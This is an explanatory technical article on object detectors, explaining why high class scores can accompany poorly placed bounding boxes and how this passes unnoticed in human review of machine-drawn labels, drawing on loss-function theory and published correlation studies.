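# Confident classification with poor localisation in object detectors, and why it escapes human review

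## Boxes, class scores and the review of machine-drawn labels

An object detector is a program that finds objects in an image, names each one and draws a box around it. Self-driving cars, robots and surveillance systems depend on detectors. The name and the box can be wrong independently of each other. For example, a detector may label a car "car" with a confidence score of 0.95 but draw a box that cuts off the front third. People who check the output often leave such boxes uncorrected, and the checked boxes are then used to train other detectors.

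### What a detector puts out

For every object it finds, a detector returns a box, a class and a score. The documentation page for a common detector in the PyTorch software library, *torchvision.models.detection.fasterrcnn_resnet50_fpn*, lists only these fields. Four numbers define the box, usually the horizontal and vertical pixel positions of its top-left and bottom-right corners. Some software stores the same rectangle as a centre, width and height, as *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) explains. *Ultralytics YOLO26*, by Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), describes YOLO26, a recent detector that returns at most 300 detections per image in its default mode. Each detection is a row of six numbers: four for the box, one for the class and one for the score.

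The score runs from 0 to 1, and most software displays it as "confidence". "Class score" is the better name, because the number usually reflects confidence in the object's category and not in its box. Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Pixel-level Quality Assessment for Oriented Object Detection*, point out that training shapes these scores to tell categories apart, so they need not reflect how well the box fits. Most detectors still rank their boxes by this score alone.

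Some detectors do account for box quality. Zhu and Huang list some with an extra output that estimates it, and others whose training builds it into the class score. Other scores include a term that can be mistaken for box quality. In YOLOE, a detector that takes the names of objects as typed prompts, the score combines the probability that a region contains any object with the probability that the object belongs to the named class. Both probabilities can be high even when the box around a dog stops at its shoulders. *User Prompting Strategies and Prompt Enhancement Methods for Open-Set Object Detection* (2026), which tested YOLOE, therefore measured the fit of the boxes separately.

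### Measuring how well a box fits

To grade a box one needs another box to hold it against. This reference box (many papers call it "ground truth") is normally the work of a human annotator. The standard measure of agreement between the two is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area the two boxes share ÷ total area the two boxes cover together

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a reference box is 100 by 100 pixels, and a drawn box of the same size is 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share a strip 80 pixels wide and 100 high, or 8,000 square pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67.

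Shifting a 20 by 20 box sideways by only 4 pixels gives the same IoU of 0.67 (320/480). The IoU depends on the shift as a fraction of the box's width. If that fraction is *s*, the IoU is (1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*).

Graders pass or fail a box by applying a threshold to its IoU. Both boxes in the example pass at 0.5, the traditional cut-off, and fail at 0.75. In whole pixels, the large box can shift up to 33 pixels in one direction and still pass at 0.5, but only 14 at 0.75. The small box can shift 6 pixels at 0.5 and 2 at 0.75. Errors in two directions add up quickly. Moving the large box 20 pixels sideways and 20 down lowers its IoU to 0.47.

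For small objects, the localisation error that an IoU threshold allows can be smaller than the error in the reference box itself. In *Can we trust bounding box annotations for object detection?*, Murrugarra-Llerena, Kirsten and Jung took the reference boxes of COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, and rounded their edges outward to whole pixels, moving each edge by less than a pixel. For a box whose shorter side is *d* pixels, the IoU between the original and rounded versions can fall close to *d*²/(*d* + 2)², which is 0.96 for a side of 100 pixels and 0.69 for a side of 10. An IoU of 0.7, which can indicate a careless box around a bus, can therefore also result from a nearly perfect box around a distant bird.

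### Ways for a box to be wrong

IoU also hides the kind of error. With a reference box of 100 by 100 pixels, four quite different mistakes come out at about 0.67:

| Error | Drawn box | Shared area ÷ total area |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 100 by 100, moved 20 pixels sideways | 8,000 ÷ 12,000 |
| Too large | 122 by 122, same centre | 10,000 ÷ 14,884 |
| Too small | 82 by 82, same centre | 6,724 ÷ 10,000 |
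| Covers only a part | 67 by 100, one side cut off | 6,700 ÷ 10,000 |

To repair the oversized box, someone has to pull in all four edges by 11 pixels each, while the partial box needs only one edge moved by 33 pixels. Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022), in *Humans Disagree with the IoU for Measuring Object Detector Localization Error*, constructed pairs of too-large and too-small boxes with equal IoU and asked people about them. People did not treat the two as equal.

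Methods also don't make these mistakes equally often. *Image Co-localization by Mimicking a Good Detector's Confidence Score Distribution* (2016) sorted the boxes from its method for locating an object that several images have in common. In 19.9% of cases, the box contained the whole reference box but had an IoU below 0.5. In 3.1%, the box was entirely inside the reference box. These figures come from one old method on one dataset, and other detectors may draw boxes that are too small more often than boxes that are too large.

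Most error counts ignore these differences and use only the class and the IoU. They usually define a localisation error as a box with the right class and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. *You Only Look Once* (2015) reports that, by this definition, the first YOLO detector made more localisation errors than all other errors combined. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) kept the same limits as defaults in *TIDE*, a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, and gave duplicates, wrong classes and boxes on empty background their own categories. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) still sorts boxes this way.

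However, studies do not define these categories in quite the same way. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts duplicate detections as localisation errors, so its totals are not directly comparable with those from TIDE. More importantly for anyone who has to correct boxes, all four boxes in the table count as correct under the 0.5 rule. "Misplaced box" is therefore a more useful term here. It means a box with the right class whose position or size is wrong enough to need correction. Studies differ on how wrong that is, so any figure for misplaced boxes has to include the IoU range used.

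### How average precision treats a misplaced box

Researchers mostly summarise a detector's performance in one figure, average precision (AP). To calculate it for a single class, they collect the detector's boxes for that class from all test images and sort them by class score, highest first. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a reference box passes the threshold. Each reference box can match only one of the detector's boxes. At each step down the list, they compute precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of reference boxes found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and the mean over all classes gives the overall figure for the detector.

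In this procedure, a misplaced box whose overlap with the true box falls below the threshold counts as a false alarm and may also leave its object counted as missed, while one above the threshold incurs no penalty. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020) object in *One Metric to Measure them All* that AP at a given threshold does not distinguish a perfect box from one that barely passes.

COCO partly addresses this by averaging AP over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted box from the worked example passes four of the ten. But the average combines naming errors, misses and poor placement into one number, so a reader cannot tell which of them lowered a detector's score.

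Bolya and colleagues graded one set of COCO detections from Mask R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, at five IoU thresholds. AP was 61.7 at 0.5, 49.7 at 0.7 and 12.0 at 0.9. They also calculated how much AP would rise if every localisation error were corrected to match its reference box. The gain was 6.2 points at 0.5 and 55.1 at 0.9. Because the boxes, names and scores were the same throughout, these differences came only from the stricter requirement on placement. A good result at 0.5 is therefore a poor guide to whether a person would want to adjust the boxes.

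### Which boxes survive, and what their scores mean

A reviewer sees only a fraction of the boxes a detector computes. The conventional mode of YOLO26 produces 8,400 candidate boxes for an image, many of them on the same object. Non-maximum suppression is meant to remove the duplicates. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes how the software keeps the highest-scoring box, removes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO26, sets the default overlap limit at an IoU of 0.5 and drops boxes with scores under 0.25.

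The IoU in this step measures the overlap between predicted boxes. A new image has no reference box yet, so the detector chooses among overlapping candidates by score alone. Jocher and colleagues note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still work this way. YOLO26 does not by default, because it is trained to match a single prediction to each object, which leaves few duplicates to remove. It still gives each box one score.

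Calibration is the agreement between scores and outcomes. If a detector is well calibrated, 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. But "correct" depends on an IoU threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, a calibrated score of 0.8 means that 80% of such boxes have the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5, which could be 0.55 or 0.95. Calibration also tends to get worse when new images differ from the training images, a known problem that *Losing the name before the box* (2026) mentions in its study of retrained detectors. People who label data often work on new kinds of images, so they cannot assume that the scores are calibrated.

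### The review of machine-drawn boxes

Detectors learn from large numbers of labelled images, and drawing every box by hand is slow and expensive, so an existing detector usually draws boxes on new images first. A reviewer, who may be a paid annotator, a crowd worker or an expert, then accepts the boxes, adjusts their edges, changes a class or adds an object the detector missed. Engineers use the reviewed boxes as reference boxes to train or test the next detector. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, describe this as the standard workflow for large labelling projects and warn that uncorrected errors compound from one round of training to the next.

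If a reviewer accepts the box that sits 20 pixels too far right in a test set, that box becomes the reference. A later detector that places its box perfectly will then get an IoU of 0.67 and fail at the 0.75 threshold, while one that repeats the original mistake will get an IoU of 1.

Reference boxes are far from perfect even when people draw them from scratch, so machine-drawn boxes enter a process that already lets errors through. Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues compared the hand-drawn boxes in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, with boxes computed from detailed outlines of the same objects. For bottles, about 15% of the pairs had an IoU below 0.5. Some of this mismatch reflects disagreement about how to box a partly hidden object. Annotators also make mistakes. Bolya and colleagues examined the 100 highest-scoring localisation errors of Mask R-CNN on COCO and traced 30 to bad annotations.

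Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues contrast two kinds of mistake a reviewer may face. If a cyclist is labelled "tram", anyone who reads the label can see the error. When a box is misplaced, the label is right and the rectangle is roughly where it should be, so the reviewer has to compare each edge of the box with the edge of the object to find the fault. The interface typically shows a score for the class but none for the position. The contrast is plausible, but the researchers argue for it without measuring it. Their trial with 120 participants kept the classes fixed, so it could not show how much more easily people catch a wrong class than a misplaced box.

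A wrong class is wrong for every purpose, but error in a box's position is a matter of degree, and how much is acceptable depends on the use. Bolya and colleagues give the example of a tumour detector, where finding the tumour arguably matters more than its exact outline because a doctor can correct the position. They contrast this with a robot arm, which may fumble its grip because of a slight error. A reviewer who has a few seconds per image and no stated tolerance has to judge by eye whether a box is close enough.

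This raises the question of why training and box selection so readily give a high class score to a poorly placed box, and how large the gap between class score and box placement is in detectors that researchers have measured. It also raises the question of why reviewers still accept such a box when they can see the image and move the edges.

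## Theory: why a high class score does not imply a well-placed box

Much of the mismatch between a detector's class scores and the placement of its boxes comes from how training labels examples. For each training image, the detector computes many candidate boxes. The training software compares them with the reference boxes and gives each candidate a target score. Traditionally, this target is 1 if the candidate's IoU with a reference box of the class reaches a threshold *t*, often 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

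### What a yes-or-no target teaches

A loss function turns the difference between the score *p* and the target *y* into a penalty, and training adjusts the network to make the average penalty as small as possible. The standard choice for class scores is cross-entropy:

loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

When the target is 1, the loss is −log *p*, which shrinks to zero as the score *p* approaches 1. When the target is 0, it shrinks as the score approaches 0.

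The network does not know a candidate's IoU. It has only features, the numbers it has computed from the image around the candidate, and it must give the same score to all candidates with the same features. Suppose a share π of such look-alikes reach the threshold. Their average loss is

−π log *p* − (1 − π) log(1 − *p*)

The slope of this expression is −π/*p* + (1 − π)/(1 − *p*), which equals zero when *p* = π. The best possible score is therefore

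*p* = P(IoU ≥ *t* | features)

or, in words, the probability that the box passes, given what the network can see. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, take this same probability, with *t* at 0.5, as their definition of an ideal confidence score.

Even the ideal score does not reflect how far a box exceeds the IoU threshold. Training pushes candidates at IoU 0.55 and 0.95 towards the same score of 1, and pushes one at 0.49 towards 0. Looser boxes can even score higher than mostly tight ones. Suppose nine of ten look-alike candidates have an IoU of 0.90 and the other has 0.40. Nine in ten pass the threshold, so their ideal score is 0.9. If ten other look-alike candidates all have an IoU of 0.60, they all pass, so their ideal score is 1. The second group scores higher, although its mean IoU is 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the first.

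In practice, scores and IoU tend to rise together, because features that suggest a poor fit usually also suggest some risk of failing the threshold. *Consistent Optimization for Single-Shot Object Detection* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found a clear positive correlation in RetinaNet, then a widely used detector, but the scores scattered more as IoU increased. *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) found only a weak correlation among boxes with IoU above 0.5 and attributed this to the two-valued target.

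Raising the IoU threshold for positive examples shifts the problem to higher overlaps but does not remove it. Cascade R-CNN, which Kong and colleagues discuss, trains a sequence of detectors with increasing thresholds. At a threshold of 0.7, boxes with IoUs of 0.71 and 0.99 still have the same classification target.

Many detectors replace cross-entropy with focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy penalty by (1 − *p*)^γ for positive examples and *p*^γ for negative ones. This keeps thousands of easy background candidates from dominating training. It also changes the score that minimises the expected loss. With γ = 2 and equal weights for positives and negatives, similar-looking candidates that are labelled positive 90% of the time should score about 0.69 instead of 0.9, but the score still depends only on how often they are labelled positive.

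### Targets that belong to another box

The derivation assumed that the class target describes the box the detector finally draws, but in many detectors it describes an earlier one. These detectors start with a regular grid of preset boxes, called anchors, and predict how to move and stretch each one. Kong and colleagues point out that training sets the class target using the starting box, while the software attaches the resulting score to the adjusted box.

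Suppose an object measures 100 by 100 pixels and a starting box of the same size sits 33 pixels to one side. The box's IoU with the object is just over 0.5, so its classification target is 1. The target stays 1 whether the adjustment brings the box to within 2 pixels of the object (IoU 0.96) or leaves it 25 pixels away (IoU 0.60).

Kong and colleagues illustrate a worse case with a person and a bicycle that overlap heavily. Two starting boxes match the bicycle. The adjustment moves one of them towards the person, but that box keeps its high "bicycle" score and displaces the better one. The opposite mistake occurs when a starting box below the threshold gets a target of 0, even if the adjustment then fits it closely to the object. When Kong and colleagues added a further class target for the adjusted box, RetinaNet's AP on COCO rose modestly, from 39.1 to 40.1. The added target is still a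 class label and is not graded by how well the box fits.

Some detectors use positions in the image instead of starting boxes. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) explains that a position is conventionally labelled positive if it lies near the centre of a reference box. The class target therefore does not depend on any box's IoU. A position in the middle of a lorry counts as a positive example of "lorry" even if the box predicted from it ends at the cab.

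### Separate losses and different evidence

Detectors learn box coordinates through other losses, which training adds to the class loss. *A Deformable Attention-Based Detection Transformer with Cross-Scale Feature Fusion* (2026), which describes a detector for inspecting industrial springs, uses a typical sum:

total loss = λ₁ × focal loss on the class + λ₂ × coordinate error + λ₃ × (1 − generalised IoU)

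The λs are fixed weights, and generalised IoU is a variant of IoU that still provides a useful training signal when two boxes do not overlap. The score appears only in the focal loss and the box only in the other two terms.

Such a sum does not depend on which box has the high score. For example, one positive candidate might have a score of 0.95 and an IoU of 0.60, and another of the same class a score of 0.70 and an IoU of 0.95. If they exchanged scores but kept their boxes, the total loss would stay the same. Training therefore rewards high scores and good boxes, but the sum gives no extra reward when the same candidate has both.

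Classification and localisation also need different evidence. Wu, Chen and colleagues observe in *Improvement of Classification in One-Stage Detector* (2020) that a classifier should recognise an object wherever it appears, while a box has to move whenever the object does. Features that are good for classifying a dog therefore barely change when the dog shifts by ten pixels, which makes them poor at revealing a ten-pixel error in the box. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which classification relied more on an object's most distinctive parts and localisation more on its boundary.

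*Align Deep Features for Oriented Object Detection* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes a further mismatch in aerial photographs, where ships and planes may lie at any angle but the network usually takes its features from an upright patch of fixed size. A score computed from that patch cannot closely reflect how well a tilted box fits. The paper's detector samples features from within the tilted box, then separates them into orientation-sensitive features for the box and orientation-invariant ones for the class.

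However, shared features cannot be the whole explanation. RetinaNet already has separate layers for the two tasks, and Wu and colleagues still found that its class scores did not match how well its boxes were placed. The mismatch was mostly due to low scores on well-placed boxes. In one of the ten images they tabulated, 1,087 candidates had an IoU above 0.5, but only 110 had a class score above 0.5. They concluded that classification was RetinaNet's weak point. Low scores on well-placed boxes matter here because the detector can keep a worse box with a higher score instead.

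When an object is partly hidden, its class can be clear while the position of its box remains uncertain, whatever features the detector uses. If a dog's head sticks out from behind a sofa, the class is obvious, but the detector can only guess where the dog's hidden side is. *Generalized Focal Loss* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows objects whose boundaries are unclear because of occlusion, shadow or blur, and for which even the reference box may be unreliable.

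Suppose the dog's true box starts at 0 and is equally likely to end anywhere from 60 to 100 pixels along. The detector draws the edge at 80. If the dog really ends at 60, the IoU is 60/80, or 0.75. If it ends at 100, the IoU is 80/100, or 0.80. Every possibility passes a threshold of 0.5, so the correct score under a yes-or-no training target is 1, even though the edge is off by 10 pixels on average and can be off by as much as 20.

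### How suppression keeps the worse box

Misleading scores do further damage when non-maximum suppression uses them to choose between boxes. Let the reference box span 0 to 100 on both axes, and let two candidates cover its full height:

| | Horizontal span | IoU with reference box | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0 to 62 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Box B | 0 to 93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The software keeps A because it has the higher score. B contains all of A, so their IoU is 62/93, or 0.67. This exceeds the usual limit of 0.5, so the software deletes B, even though B misses only 7 pixels of the object. The person who checks the result sees only A, which has a score of 0.96 and misses the object's last 38 pixels.

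With a limit of 0.7, the software would have kept both boxes, and someone would have had to remove the duplicate. Changing the limit could not have made the software keep B instead of the other box, because B has the lower score.

To address this directly, Jiang and colleagues trained an extra part of the network, IoU-Net, to predict each box's IoU, and ranked boxes by that prediction during suppression. If the predictions are accurate, suppression keeps B and removes A. B is then displayed with the highest class score in its cluster, A's 0.96. The reviewer now sees the better box, but its score still describes only the class.

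An experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) in *VarifocalNet* indicates how much depends on this choice. They took a trained detector with an AP of 38.5 on COCO and replaced parts of its output with the correct values before suppression. Setting the true-class score to 1 raised AP only to 43.1. Replacing the predicted boxes with the reference boxes while keeping the original scores raised it to 56.1. Keeping the predicted boxes and setting the true-class score to each box's actual IoU raised it to 74.7.

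For most objects, then, the detector had already computed a well-placed box but failed to select it. The last figure includes the benefit of knowing the right class, but that alone accounted for less than 5 points of the 36-point gain. No real detector could match this result, because it requires the ground truth, but it does show that the loss comes more from ranking the boxes than from drawing them.

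### Detection transformers still depend on the ranking

Detection transformers, a family that began with DETR in 2020, do not use suppression, and neither does YOLO26 in its default mode. A detection transformer has a fixed number of slots, called queries, and each query produces one box with its class scores. During training, an algorithm pairs each reference box with exactly one query, choosing the pairs with the lowest total cost. *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021) gives the cost of a pair as the box error minus the score for the correct class. The target for an unpaired query is "no object".

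Subtracting the class score from the box error (1 − IoU) gives 0.38 − 0.96 = −0.58 for box A and 0.07 − 0.91 = −0.84 for box B. B has the lower value, so it is matched to the object, and training pushes A's score down. After many images, the network gives duplicates low scores, so no boxes need to be deleted.

This works in training because there is a reference box to compare against. A new image has none, and the class score again decides which of perhaps 300 boxes a person sees. The old threshold allowed loose boxes but excluded very bad ones. The pairing has no minimum IoU, so every object is paired with a query even if the best available box barely touches it. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *DEIM* that the small number of queries leads to many pairs with low IoU and high scores. Focal loss, the default class loss in this family, ignores box quality, and as *Detection Transformer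 with Stable Matching* (2023) notes, it encourages every positive example to score 1. The score that minimises this loss therefore depends only on how likely a query is to be paired with an object, whatever the IoU of its box.

Many recent versions also rank candidates inside the detector, computing a large set of rough candidates and turning the highest-scoring ones into queries. *Dynamic Graph Induced Contour-aware Heat Conduction Network for Event-based Object Detection* (2025) warns that this selects some boxes that have high class scores but lie far from the object. Class scores are much better at identifying queries that are not needed. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) found that their smallest detector could drop the 100 lowest-scoring of its 300 queries with little loss of accuracy. That result does not show that class scores can choose well between A and B,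 because that choice takes place near the top of the ranking.

### Using the IoU as the target

The most direct remedy is to replace the target of 1 with the IoU itself. Let *q* be the IoU between the predicted box and its reference box for the correct class, and 0 for every other class. The loss becomes

loss = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

Averaging over look-alike candidates simply replaces *q* with its mean, so the earlier calculation now gives

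*p* = E(*q* | features)

The best score is a box's expected IoU, counted as 0 if the class is wrong. The ten boxes with an IoU of 0.60 should then score 0.60, and the mostly tight ones 0.85, which correctly ranks the tighter group higher. The half-hidden dog should score about 0.88 instead of 1.

Li and colleagues introduced this joint target in 2020. Some detectors already multiplied the class score by a separate output for box quality, but training adjusted the two outputs separately and used only positive examples for the quality output. Li and colleagues found patches of background with a predicted quality above 0.9. With a joint score, background has an explicit target of 0. *Generalized Focal Loss V2* (2020) writes the joint target as a list with one entry per class, holding the IoU at the true class and 0 everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues used the same target in VarifocalNet later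 that year. A third approach, which Zhu and Huang include in their comparison of methods, adds a loss that penalises differences between the ranking by score and the ranking by IoU.

Both 2020 methods weighted the cross-entropy loss, which affects what their scores mean. Li and colleagues multiplied it by |*q* − *p*|², which concentrates training on candidates whose score *p* is far from the target *q*. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the loss for positive examples by *q*, so well-placed boxes count for more. The score that minimises their "varifocal" loss over a group of positives is the mean of *q*² divided by the mean of *q*, which is higher than the mean IoU whenever the IoUs differ.

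The best scores for the two groups of ten boxes come out as follows:

| Training loss | Nine boxes at IoU 0.90, one at 0.40 | Ten boxes at IoU 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, yes-or-no target | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Focal loss, yes-or-no target | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Cross-entropy, IoU target | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Quality focal loss (Generalized Focal Loss) | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Varifocal loss | 0.88 | 0.60 |
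| Matchability-aware loss (DEIM) | 0.79 | 0.46 |

All four losses with an IoU-based target rank the tighter group first. The scores themselves differ between losses, so a score of 0.8 from one detector need not indicate the same fit as 0.8 from another.

The matchability-aware loss in the last row addresses the bad pairs in detection transformers, which varifocal loss barely penalises because it multiplies the penalty by *q*. A pair with an IoU of 0.05 and a score of 0.9 incurs a loss of only 0.11. Huang and colleagues removed this multiplier and used *q*^1.5 as the target, which raises the loss for the same pair to 2.28. They chose the exponent because it gave the highest AP of those they tried. With this exponent, a perfectly trained score no longer equals the expected IoU. A box with an IoU of 0.60 should score 0.46.

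Several newer detectors also use quality-based targets for the class score. In *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2025) train DEIMv2 with the matchability-aware loss and keep separate losses for the box. In *Integrating Diverse Assignment Strategies into DETRs*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) return to plain cross-entropy for positive examples, with a quality score as the target. *SparseVoxelDet* starts with a target of 1 because its early boxes are too poor to grade, then switches fully to quality-based targets by the third pass through the training data. Not all newer detectors have made this change, and the spring inspection detector of 2026 uses ordinary focal loss.

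The gains are small compared with what perfect ranking could bring. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, a detector reached an AP of 38.0 with no measure of box quality, 39.6 with a separate IoU output, and 39.9 with the joint score. Even with a better training target, the features may not contain the information needed to predict it. If the part of the network that scores A and B receives the same features for both, it will give them the same score under any loss. VarifocalNet therefore reads features from nine points placed according to the predicted box, including its four corners and one point on each side, so that the score can depend on where the box lies.

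### One number for two doubts

With an IoU target and plain cross-entropy, the best score is a product:

score = P(class is right) × mean IoU when the class is right

Neither factor can exceed 1, so a score of 0.95 requires both to be at least 0.95. If a detector achieved this ideal, a very high score would indicate a well-placed box, at least on average.

A lower score can reflect doubt about the class or about the box. A detector that is certain it sees a dog, but expects its box to have an IoU of 0.60, should give a score of 0.60. So should a detector that expects an IoU of 0.95 but is only 63% sure that the animal is a dog. The reviewer sees 0.60 in both cases, but needs to move an edge of the box in the first and check the class in the second. A reviewer who takes "confidence" to mean confidence in the class may see that the animal is clearly a dog, decide that the detector was too cautious,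 and accept the box. LaECE, a measure of calibration, compares scores with a product that also combines classification and localisation, so it cannot separate the two kinds of doubt either.

The mean also does not show how much the IoU varies. A group of boxes that all have an IoU of 0.75 should get the same score as a group in which half have an IoU of 1.00 and half have 0.50, although only the second group contains boxes that need no correction.

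In detectors that search for objects named in a text prompt, the score can also depend on how specific the wording is. Soon and Hsieh kept the image and the box fixed and made the wording less specific, for example by changing "a dog" to "an object". Across eight categories, the average score from GroundingDINO, one such detector, fell from 0.403 to 0.194. Soon and Hsieh also found lower scores for small objects, which they attribute partly to noisier features when a detector averages over fewer pixels.

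A detector can hold more detailed information about a box than the reviewer sees. *RiO-DETRv2* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for tilted objects that predicts a range of likely positions for each of the box's four edges and a range of likely angles. It trains the class score towards a measure of the whole box's quality, then adjusts the score using the spread of those ranges. One of the smaller versions reached an AP of 56.4 at an IoU threshold of 0.75, up from 51.0 for its predecessor, while AP at 0.5 stayed almost level (79.9 and 79.6). Several parts of the design changed at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of the score. The adjusted score may help the software rank boxes, but because it is a single number, it cannot show a reviewer which edge is in doubt.

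## Tests of detectors: how closely class scores follow box quality

Researchers run a detector on labelled images and compare each box's class score with its intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well the box overlaps the labelled one. These tests can show how often high-scoring boxes are misplaced and whether a different ranking would have picked better ones. They cannot show whether a person would notice the errors, because nobody looks at the boxes during the test and IoU does not distinguish between kinds of error.

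### Correlations on everyday photographs

In an early study from 2018, Jiang and colleagues measured how closely class scores follow IoU, as the starting point for IoU-Net. They trained a standard detector of the time on COCO and examined its boxes before non-maximum suppression, keeping only those whose IoU with an object was above 0.5. The Pearson correlation between class score and IoU was 0.217, so a linear fit would explain less than 5% of the variation in IoU. The IoU estimates from the predictor they added had a correlation of 0.617 with the actual IoU, which would explain 38% of the variation.

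The choice of boxes probably lowered both figures. Leaving out everything below an IoU of 0.5 removes the boxes that most clearly deserve a low score, and a correlation usually shrinks when one of the two quantities has less room to vary. Suppose scores rise with IoU along a straight line, with even scatter, and the correlation over all candidates is 0.6. If the cut halves the standard deviation of the IoU, the correlation among the remaining boxes is

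0.6 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.6² + 0.6² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.35

Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.217 after the cut would correspond to about 0.41 before it, so 0.217 is not comparable with a figure from a sample that includes boxes on empty background. The contrast with 0.617 still holds, because both figures come from boxes above the same cut-off. The narrower sample is also more relevant to a reviewer, who needs to know which of the boxes already on the object to adjust.

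Jiang and colleagues trained their predictor on randomly altered copies of the reference boxes in the training images, rather than on the detector's own output. They discarded any copy whose IoU with the original fell below 0.5, then sampled evenly across the remaining range of IoU so that loose boxes were as common as tight ones. A small two-layer network learned to predict each altered box's IoU from its image features. Software can calculate the IoU of every altered box, so the method needs no extra labelling.

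During suppression, IoU-Net ranks boxes by this predicted IoU instead of by class score. Jiang and colleagues found that ranking by class score led suppression to delete more than half of the boxes with an IoU above 0.9. They counted only the best box for each object, so duplicates did not inflate the figure. Ranking by predicted IoU kept more of these boxes.

The predictor can also improve a box. Software moves the edges in small steps that raise the predicted IoU, and stops when it no longer rises. This added 0.8 points of AP to Cascade R-CNN, whereas repeating the detector's ordinary box adjustment eventually lowered AP.

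In *Correlation Loss*, Kahraman, Oksuz and colleagues (2023) measured the correlation between class scores and IoUs before and after the detector filters its boxes. A reviewer sees only the boxes that remain after filtering. They used Spearman's coefficient, which compares the order of the scores with the order of the IoUs and ignores the size of the differences. For the final output, they calculated the coefficient for each COCO class, using only correct boxes (those with an IoU of at least 0.5), and then averaged it over classes. Most of their comparisons use ATSS, a common baseline detector from 2020.

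| Detector | Boxes compared | Number compared with IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' baseline | Before suppression, IoU above 0.5 | Class score | 0.217 (Pearson) |
| Same baseline | Before suppression, IoU above 0.5 | Predicted IoU | 0.617 (Pearson) |
| ATSS, focal loss | Before suppression, within each image | Class score | 0.273 (Spearman) |
| ATSS, focal loss | Final correct boxes, within each class | Class score | 0.403 (Spearman) |
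| ATSS, quality focal loss | Final correct boxes, within each class | Joint score | 0.457 (Spearman) |
| Sparse R-CNN | Final correct boxes, within each class | Class score | 0.375 (Spearman) |
| DETR | Final correct boxes, within each class | Class score | 0.470 (Spearman) |

Training on the IoU itself, which in theory fixes the ranking, raised the correlation for ATSS by only about 0.05. Kahraman and colleagues got almost the same improvement, to 0.452, by adding a loss that directly rewards agreement between scores and IoUs. Among the correlations measured on final output, DETR had the highest, with neither remedy. Sparse R-CNN, which also works without non-maximum suppression, had the lowest, so these results don't show whether removing suppression raises or lowers the correlation.

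A high correlation does not show that a detector's boxes are good. One version of ATSS had the highest within-image correlation in the comparison (0.338) and the lowest AP (37.7). Kahraman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a detector ranks its boxes perfectly but every box has an IoU below 0.5. Conversely, if every box had an IoU close to 0.95, the correlation could be near zero even though the boxes would need no correction.

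### What better ranking would be worth

Kahraman and colleagues also measured how much the imperfect order lowers AP. They kept the final boxes of ATSS with focal loss and redistributed the scores of the correct ones so that the best-fitting box in each class had the highest score. AP rose from 38.7 to 48.7. When they reversed the order, AP was 30.2, so the detector's own ranking was slightly less than halfway from the worst order to the best. Testing only at an IoU threshold of 0.5 does not reveal the problem. AP at that threshold was 57.6 in all three cases, because exchanging scores among boxes that all count as correct does not change it.

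*Seeing without Looking* (Pato, Negrinho and Aguiar, 2019) rescored the false alarms as well. For one version of Faster R-CNN, AP rose from 36.4 to 44.1 when every matched box was scored 1 and every other box 0. Using each matched box's IoU as its score raised AP to 51.7. About half of the 15-point gain therefore came from separating correct boxes from false alarms, and the other half from ranking the correct boxes by fit. The gain in the VarifocalNet experiment was larger, at 36 points, partly because that experiment changed the scores before suppression, when the better boxes were still available.

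All of these gains are upper limits because they require the reference boxes. Pato and colleagues also trained a network to predict the ideal scores from the classes, scores and positions of all the boxes in an image, without using the image. The network gained between 0.5 and 1 point.

### Newer detectors

Researchers usually evaluate current detectors by AP, and few have published correlations between class score and IoU. There appear to be none for YOLO26, RF-DETR or DEIMv2. Hu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.763 for RiO-DETRv2, but it relates box error to how sharply the detector predicts edge positions, not to its class score. The figures for DETR and Sparse R-CNN are among the few available for detectors without suppression, and both designs are more than five years old.

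Some newer evidence supports the class score as a guide to box quality. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) found that final boxes with low scores tend to have low IoU, and treats confidence as a sign of localisation quality as well as of class. This fits the moderate correlations Kahraman and colleagues found. It gives reviewers a reason to check low-scoring boxes closely, but it doesn't justify skipping high-scoring ones.

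Even a predicted IoU can be misleading for tilted boxes in aerial photographs. Zhu and Huang plotted it against the true IoU and found high predictions for some badly placed boxes. They think this happens because the detector draws its box from an internal estimate of where the object lies, then in effect compares the box with that same estimate, so the two agree even when the estimate is wrong.

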